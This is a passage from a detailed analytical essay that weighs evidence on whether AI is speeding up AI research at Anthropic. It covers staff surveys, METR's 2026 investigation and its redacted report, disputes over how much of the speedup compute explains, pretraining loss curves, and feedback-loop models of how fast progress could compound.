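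Other considerations point to a higher figure. If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything besides coding, the Cobb–Douglas result rises from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone was about 2.5x, which would make overall AI progress about 1.4 times as fast under Greenblatt's formulas.

Engineers would be nearly three times as fast by June 2026 on Redwood Research's path to powerful AI by March 2027, whereas Greenblatt expected 1.75x at the end of the year. If labour uplift was 2.5x in the second quarter, engineers probably had a larger speedup, because they spend more of their time coding than researchers do. That would put Anthropic close to the fast path. But Greenblatt estimated labour uplift in August at 1.7x, much nearer his slower forecast. Informed observers' estimates of the current speedup therefore differed by nearly as much as the two forecasts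 did.

### How Claude's research decisions compare with people's

These code counts don't measure research taste, which AI would need to become a Superhuman AI Researcher. Anthropic tested one part of it using sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only what had happened up to then, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

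At moments when the researchers had chosen badly, Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat them 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was beating them 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researchers had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

If a quarter of research decisions were like the weak ones and the rest were like the strong ones, a model with these scores would make the better choice about 31% of the time. Researchers would do worse if they handed every decision to it, but might gain from asking for its opinion when they are unsure. The increase from 51% to 64% suggests that models are getting better at these decisions, unless the judge was biased towards suggestions from newer models.

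Anthropic also gave agents the entire research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

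Such successes can look bigger at first than they are. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, some said it had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than claimed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace

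Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the version in force in April 2026, AI would reach the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying computing power.

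Anthropic's models were already improving faster. The company tracks them with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, AECI scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic set the start of that period.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said AI had not helped much. The company acknowledged that it could not publish the supporting details. It also argued that any acceleration so far came from older models and so did not count towards Mythos Preview's own effect. Greenblatt drew the opposite conclusion, that if weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

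Finally, Anthropic relied on its estimate that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the reported 4x. Later figures are hard to reconcile with this. If a doubling takes 40x, then 12x, the informal figure from autumn, should make progress only 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. Yet by August the company's central estimate was just below two. It may have changed how it converts productivity into progress, or started to rely on other evidence. Greenblatt's formulas instead imply that 12x would make progress almost three times as fast, well above the doubling that METR later estimated. Either staff overstate their productivity gain or, as Cotra suspected, new ideas have become harder to find.

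Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated threshold. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs. The threshold does not require proof that AI is responsible.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It gave METR a more detailed private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration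 of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models in use on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold by then. Around the same time, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public in the United States that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's findings to mean that it already had.

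METR criticized Anthropic's February report for mainly considering whether AI could replace the company's researchers. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously even if no model could fully replace a researcher. A forecaster who waited for full replacement could therefore miss most of the acceleration.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

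Anthropic sells coding tools, and customers are more likely to buy them if its own engineers appear to benefit. Investors may pay more for a company whose research is speeding up. *When AI builds itself* argues that the world should be able to slow down or pause AI development, and a large speedup makes that argument more urgent. Staff have their own reasons to be optimistic, because they build the product they are assessing and many enjoy using it.

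Anthropic has reasons to prefer a low figure in its risk reports. Crossing its own threshold draws attention from governments and the public, and Anthropic said in its February report that it would have to publish more comprehensive reports if it became less confident in the models' limits. Some of the flaws METR found in the February survey would also have made models look less capable. For example, Anthropic followed up with people who had given worrying answers, which could have pressured them to change their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of those conversations.

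The size of a reported figure therefore depends partly on what Anthropic is using it for. In *When AI builds itself*, the company highlighted an eightfold rise in code but admitted that this figure overstated the gain. In the August risk report, it told the public that the factor was below two without saying how close to two its estimate was. Its published results don't all favour one side, however. It disclosed that the models' suggestions were usually worse than researchers' good decisions, and that early claims about Mythos Preview turned out to be overstated when checked.

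The wording in the share filing is only moderately informative, because companies list many possible risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic commits to very little by writing "may". But its risk assessments also moved steadily closer to the threshold, which it had reason to avoid crossing. In April it wrote that AI had fallen well short of doubling the pace, and by August its private estimate was just under a doubling. Optimism about its products can't easily explain that change, because a higher estimate in a risk report brings the company more scrutiny.

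## The outside investigation of Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic produced all of these surveys and work records itself. METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly for data analysis.

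In its report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR published a measurement that supports the doubling, but the 80% is a judgement that depends much more on evidence outsiders can't see.

### How METR measured the change of pace

The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of tests together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

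chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter *a* measures how sharply a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Epoch scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

METR compared the growth of AECI between March 2024 and October 2025 with its growth since then:

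acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The result was a 1.9x increase in Anthropic's pace of gains. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments by a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. At that earlier pace, Anthropic would have needed about two years to make the last year's gains.

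The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x. It is wide because a company releases only a few leading models a year, and their scores don't fall exactly on a line. The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1x (almost no acceleration) to 2.9x.

The choice of baseline alone can change the result this much. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives AECI scores for three Claude models released about four months apart. The table divides the recent pace of 29 points a year by the pace between each pair of these models.

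| Baseline | Points gained | Points per year | Acceleration since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6 Sonnet | 130 to 133 | 9 | 3.2x |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 133 to 140 | 21 | 1.4x |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 130 to 140 | 15 | 1.9x |

METR's baseline covers nineteen months, so no single model affects it this much. But Anthropic's estimates in April had also depended heavily on where it split the trend.

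### Unreleased models and other developers' models

METR's chart includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding the most recent of these raised the estimate from about 1.7x, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9x. He also thinks the unreleased models matter because they continued to improve quickly after Mythos Preview. With released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace.

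dprkay found that the data also fit a smaller jump at Mythos followed by moderately faster growth, at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On this reading, the acceleration matters less for forecasts, because a one-time jump doesn't imply faster progress in later years as a steeper slope would. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as released ones and score within two points of them. If they are versions of the same underlying models, as dprkay suspects, the chart has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

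When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the later gain is only a correction and the lower estimate would be closer to the truth. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would inflate their scores and make the higher estimate more accurate. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

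| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Before METR added the latest unreleased models | About 1.7x |
| dprkay's slope after a jump at Mythos | 1.63x |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4x |
| METR, across other methods of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x (plausibly 1.3x to 3x) |

### From index points to overall progress

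METR based its overall judgement of about 2x on the interviews and confidential data as well as the AECI result, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. It limits the conclusion to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can check the result. METR is uncertain how closely progress on these tasks tracks progress on messier work, where forecasters with long timelines expect AI to fall short.

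Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks in the index. In a formula like Epoch's, raising a score from 99% to 99.5% takes about as much extra ability as raising it from 50% to 67%, so a few badly worded questions can greatly shift a leading model's estimated ability. This makes recent scores less reliable than older ones, though it could bias the estimated acceleration in either direction.

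The index also has no natural unit, so nobody can show that a gain from 150 to 160 is as much progress as one from 130 to 140. The steady growth of past scores is a practical reason to treat the steps as equal, and METR's comparison depends on it. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons the acceleration might be smaller than it looks.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

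A table in the report lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe. They include important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR does not give separate acceleration figures for the different stages of training a model, or say how much of the acceleration in each stage AI caused. It says readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. According to METR, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it.

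Outsiders can check part of the benchmark result, because Epoch and others test released models independently. Outsiders can also look for the same change of slope in the public index and redraw METR's chart, as dprkay did. For unreleased models, they have only the scores METR published. They can check METR's view of what caused the acceleration only against public information about computing power and what staff say.

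Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended on data that the company supplied. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

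METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which gives it a reason to be gentle. But it still reported findings that were not especially convenient for Anthropic, including that the company's models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

### How METR arrived at 80%

Forecasters who use the speedup as a test need to know how much of it AI caused. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 can accept that Anthropic is moving faster because it has hired more people or bought more chips. A speedup caused mostly by AI assistance would be harder to reconcile with the view that AI gives researchers little help.

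METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On METR's account, most of the acceleration came from AI helping people, and METR did not find that AI was doing research on its own. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

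The timing fits poorly with a simple version of this account. AECI began to rise faster around October 2025, but Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of only about 1.25x around then. Even if that figure is the true labour uplift, Greenblatt's formulas imply that overall progress was only 9% faster. Better models also take months to develop, so those released in late 2025 depended partly on earlier research.

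METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% applies only to autumn 2026. AI's contribution may have grown as another cause faded, with the two together producing a nearly straight line. If so, the 1.9x is an average over a year in which AI's contribution changed a lot, and it doesn't show how fast that contribution is growing now.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

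Tadepalli accepts METR's acceleration but credits much of it to experiment compute. METR ruled out only faster growth in the compute for training runs.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also uses K times the experiment compute. With Greenblatt's exponents:

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labour contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and compute contributes 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, and so attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The remaining 20% is METR's allowance for other causes.

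Some of METR's interviews support this. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which of them worked. Another said that code was no longer a bottleneck but ideas and compute still were. However, METR reported that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can buy what it needs, which is compatible with compute having contributed a lot.

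Tadepalli considers three objections:

- Extra compute may become more expensive as Anthropic uses more, because it has to outbid other buyers or take chips away from paying customers. The company would then buy less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.
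- Anthropic may have been slow to move compute to experiments. To bring AI's share to 80%, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company whose managers presumably discuss little else.
- Labour may matter much more than Greenblatt's exponents suggest. An exponent of 0.9 would restore most of AI's share. But Epoch's estimates have AI companies spending less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a much lower exponent.

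All of this assumes that experiment compute rose above its earlier trend, and nobody outside Anthropic has shown that it did. For overall progress to double in the way Tadepalli describes, experiment compute would have to be about 2.5 times what it would have been without AI. You finds that Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If experiment compute used to grow fourfold a year too, it would have had to grow tenfold in one year to reach 2.5 times its trend. That would require Anthropic to give experiments a much larger share of its chips.

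Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Several years of these figures, unlike a single snapshot, could show whether experiment compute sped up.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. METR's 80% could be right if it includes the effect of compute that Anthropic bought only because AI had made its researchers faster. Tadepalli's 44% is the better estimate of how much AI would have accelerated research with the compute Anthropic already had.

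The table shows the AI-attributable acceleration for each share, calculated by multiplying the increase in pace by AI's share and adding 1. If the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the acceleration is 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8x.

| Overall pace | AI causes 80% of the increase | AI causes 44% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.13x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.18x |
| 2x | 1.8x | 1.44x |
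| 3x | 2.6x | 1.88x |

If the causes multiply each other's effects instead of adding, the figures for a doubled pace are slightly lower, at 1.74x and 1.36x. Uncertainty about the pace matters at least as much as the dispute over how much of the speedup is due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of it, the range of 1.3x to 3x that METR finds plausible for the pace puts AI's contribution anywhere from a modest gain to well over a doubling.

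### Did reasoning models arrive late at Anthropic?

AI progress had already accelerated once, before coding agents were very useful. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI examined four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results, tested how well each predicted later ones, then added more results and repeated the test.

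Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Overall, two straight lines fit the scores best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies began releasing reasoning models in 2024 and train them heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. These models brought an immediate jump in scores, which then grew two to three times as fast.

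nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, used this history after METR's report to argue for a different cause. In the public index, the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change that year, but their growth roughly doubled in late 2025. The best models in the industry didn't accelerate twice. Each company accelerated once, by about the same factor, at different times. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change shouldn't be the same improvement from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving about a year later.

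The AECI scores that Kaplan published for OpenAI's models support part of this. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scores 127, and o3, a reasoning model released eleven months later, scores 149. OpenAI therefore gained about 24 points a year, close to Anthropic's recent 29, before AI could do much research work. The one-off jump when reasoning models appeared inflates OpenAI's rate somewhat, but the scores still show that a company can improve its models this fast without much help from AI.

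Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, could already reason at length, and METR's baseline includes the eight months after its release. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore works only if Anthropic didn't start using reinforcement learning on a really large scale until later that year. This is plausible and would fit METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It would also help explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4x when all developers' models are included, if OpenAI's earlier gains made the baseline steeper.

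If a new training method caused the change, growth should settle at a higher but steady rate, as nostalgebraist thinks OpenAI's did. If AI is speeding up research and each model helps more than the last, growth should keep getting faster. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 cover too short a period to show which explanation is right. Epoch had the same difficulty with its longer record, because several curves that steepen continuously predicted almost as well as its pair of straight lines.

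Even industry-wide revenue growth can be a misleading sign of acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* showed in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, which didn't require either company's own growth rate to rise.

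### Larger training runs and tuning to benchmarks

Mythos models are larger than the Opus models that preceded them, so larger training runs might explain the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which counts against this explanation. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, also provides evidence against it. The report describes a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, in many cases far fewer, and that outsiders often overestimate the figure. Because he said "most", there could be exceptions, and Mythos Preview is the most likely one. But a single unusually large model would produce a jump and would not explain the continued growth after Mythos.

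Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated their training on this kind of task. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted and which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on work without such checks may not have sped up as much. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

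The gains may still be real, since a model that gets better at programming is more useful to AI researchers even if its marketing plans don't improve. But the same AECI acceleration would be weaker evidence of early AGI if it came mainly from the subjects that are easiest to train models in.

### Whether the loss curves bend too

Pretraining loss is a check that uses no benchmark questions. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is measured after the model has learned from a huge amount of text but before reinforcement learning. Companies usually keep it secret, but OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic published its own on 4 December.

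*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The earlier figure leaves out most of what OpenAI achieved in those years, so overall progress hasn't become seven times as fast. According to Kaplan, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, although o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 12 points lower than o3. The gains between GPT-4o and o3 came mainly from reinforcement learning, which this measure can't detect.

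The old slope was also unusually shallow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that the decline resumed with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may result from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions that the sample was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for newer models dividing text into different units than GPT-4 does.

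The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that requires no help from AI. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated ideas at once and use computing power that had grown in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that month's model as two years of research coming together. The next big improvement came five or six months later, which was long enough for one or more large training runs. gw doesn't insist on this explanation, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR's researchers for leaving it out.

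If the fast decline comes from OpenAI catching up, it should end once OpenAI has caught up. If AI assistance is the main cause, the decline should continue at the same rate or steepen. AI may also have helped OpenAI catch up, so the two explanations overlap, and nine months of data can't separate them.

Anthropic's curve is more directly relevant to METR's findings, but harder to compare with OpenAI's. Each company measures loss on its own data, so Kaplan says only the slopes are comparable. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that loss drops sharply for the November model, which also scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

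That drop came more than a year after AECI began to rise faster, and after METR's team had left, so it can't explain the acceleration that METR measured. Part of that acceleration probably came from post-training, as OpenAI's did in 2024. The three Claude Sonnet models in the baseline had nearly equal losses, yet their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140. The November model may be the start of a steeper decline in Anthropic's loss, or a single jump like the one some readers saw at Mythos. The next few models should show which.

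## Whether a large speedup implies an early AGI

If METR is right, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, mostly because of AI. A doubled pace by itself would only halve the remaining time to AGI. A forecaster who expected AGI in thirty years at the old pace would now expect it in fifteen, which is still a long timeline. To expect AGI within five years, the forecaster would also have to assume either that the speedup will keep growing or that AI that helps this much must already be close to AGI.

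Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, takes METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research (*Updates from METR report*, 2026), because AI already helps more than Davidson expected and its help is growing faster. Davidson considers the finding only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, and is less confident of that than Lifland and colleagues.

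Before METR's investigation, people disagreed even about the first question. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, describes some observers who saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, and others who saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### A loop that can compound or fade

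Better AI raises labour uplift, which speeds up software progress and so produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show why this loop might not lead to an intelligence explosion: ideas also get harder to find. With compute and human staff held fixed, progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI adds more research effort than the next improvement requires. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

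Suppose the efficiency of a company's algorithms used to double every eight months, and AI has just cut that to four. Suppose also that each doubling takes twice as much research effort as the last. In the compounding case, each doubling improves AI enough to multiply research effort by 2.5, so the next doubling takes 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8 times as long. In the fading case, effort grows only 1.6-fold, so the next doubling takes 1.25 times as long.

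| Doubling of efficiency | Compounding: months taken | Compounding: total months | Fading: months taken | Fading: total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3.2 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Third | 2.6 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 15.3 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 23.1 |
| Fifth | 1.6 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 32.8 |

Measurements of software progress over the first four months would show a doubling in both cases. In the fading case, the fourth doubling takes almost eight months, so the speedup has almost disappeared by then. In the compounding case, software improves sixteenfold in a year. Cotra is referring to this kind of growth when she writes that naively extrapolating Anthropic's acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

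Taken literally, the compounding case produces infinitely many doublings by the twentieth month. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that forecasters have neglected how long each cycle of improvement takes. If a company needs at least two months to train a new model and put it to work, the doublings in the example stop getting shorter after the fourth. Efficiency then improves at a steady 64-fold a year, compared with less than threefold before AI helped.

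### Progress when the loop is too weak to compound

Compute will probably grow, which would keep progress in the fading case from slowing all the way back to the old pace. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how fast progress would be if AI had automated AI research, compute kept growing steadily, and the feedback loop was too weak for progress to accelerate without more compute.

Let r be the strength of the loop, so that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further improvement of r%. That improvement leads to another, and so on. The total is:

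1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the loop doubles the growth rate of software. If r reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the calculator no longer applies.

Progress also gets a second boost in this model. After automation, the research workforce grows with compute rather than at the pace of hiring, because more compute lets a company run more AI researchers and train better ones. Davidson's quick best guesses for both effects make software progress 3.3 times as fast. If software supplies half of normal progress, overall progress is 2.1 times as fast.

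Greenblatt's exponents give a similar answer. Suppose doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, and labour has an exponent of 0.55. Then r is 0.55, and the loop multiplies growth by 1 ÷ 0.45, or 2.2. If staff and compute previously grew at the same rate, and the AI workforce grows twice as fast as staff did, research effort before counting the loop grows 0.55 × 2 + 0.45, or 1.55 times as fast. Multiplying 1.55 by 2.2 gives a 3.4x speedup.

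So AI could automate all of AI research and double the pace of progress without the pace rising any further. Someone who thought AGI was thirty years away could accept this and still expect it to take fifteen. Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace while people still did the most important parts of model training, which could mean its feedback loop is stronger than Davidson's guesses imply. But a sudden rise in labour uplift also produces a temporary burst of progress, as in the fading case, and one year of data can't show whether the faster pace will last.

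### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop by multiplying three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points from better software

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than one.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of one. It estimates how much better software raises ECI scores from the historical relationship between those scores and training compute. If doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute, it adds about 4.5 points. With a return of one, research effort therefore has to double for every 4.5 points gained, or grow about 15% per point.

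The paper estimates how fast effort has actually grown by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. For the end, it uses the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. Quadrupling over 16 points means doubling every eight points, or growing 9% per point. On these numbers the loop has a strength of 0.56, too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker.

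The result is sensitive to assumptions that nobody outside the companies can check. By one published estimate, which counts every stage of training, software improves tenfold a year, and that would more than double the return to research. But if experiment compute matters too, a 4x gain in labour raises research effort by less than 4x.

| Assumptions | Effort must double every | Effort has doubled every | Does the loop compound? |
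|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 4.5 points | 8 points | No |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 9.4 points | 8 points | Yes |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.55 | 4.5 points | 14.5 points | No |
| Both changes | 9.4 points | 14.5 points | No |

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam draws on the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. If labour has an exponent of one third, as the spending figures suggest, the loop falls short by a factor of 5.3, near the bottom of Naam's range.

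All these figures are averages over more than a year, and the loop may have strengthened during that time. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But staff reports from Anthropic don't clearly show such a trend in 2026. Staff reported 4x in March and, informally, 12x in autumn. If the company's models improved at the pace METR measured, they gained about 17 points between those reports. Tripling over 17 points means doubling about every 11 points, which is slightly slower than before.

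Davidson reads the same period more favourably. Anthropic's models made progress that would have taken about two years at the old pace, and this apparently produced much more extra labour than Davidson had expected. The two readings are compatible, because a loop can be much stronger than Davidson expected and still fall short of the threshold.

Davidson also points out that if AI didn't cause the acceleration, and hiring and experiment compute didn't speed up either, then the same research effort must have produced more progress. This is a difficulty for sceptics because a higher return to research also strengthens the feedback loop. They can avoid this conclusion if a single new method, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, temporarily made progress easier.

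Some of the evidence for acceleration is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to researchers. But it also means research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If software progress hasn't sped up as much, the return to research has fallen.

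They also cite Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without people. His forecast is more about automation than acceleration, because AI systems could build their successors without people even if each one took longer to build than the last.

### Experiments still need chips

The researcher Ege Erdil argues that hardware determines how fast AI progresses. According to *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, which summarises his case, every major algorithmic advance so far took between 1,000 and 100,000 GPU-days of experiments (GPUs are the chips that companies use to train AI). Automated researchers could propose many more ideas, but they would still have to wait for chips and electricity, which are both hard to expand quickly. Local opposition helped stop at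 least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

This limit may barely be noticeable at first. While labour is scarce, AI that helps researchers speeds up progress a lot. As labour becomes abundant, experiments take up most of the remaining time, and each better model adds less research effort. A feedback loop that compounds at a labour uplift of 5x could therefore fade at 50x. A forecaster who believes this can accept all of METR's findings and still expect progress to level off well before AGI.

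METR's finding does count against the most extreme version. Davidson notes that if extra labour were almost useless without extra compute, progress couldn't have doubled mostly because of AI while training compute grew as before. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute caps progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling doesn't test that. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also greatly increased its experiment compute, the finding is weaker evidence even against the extreme version.

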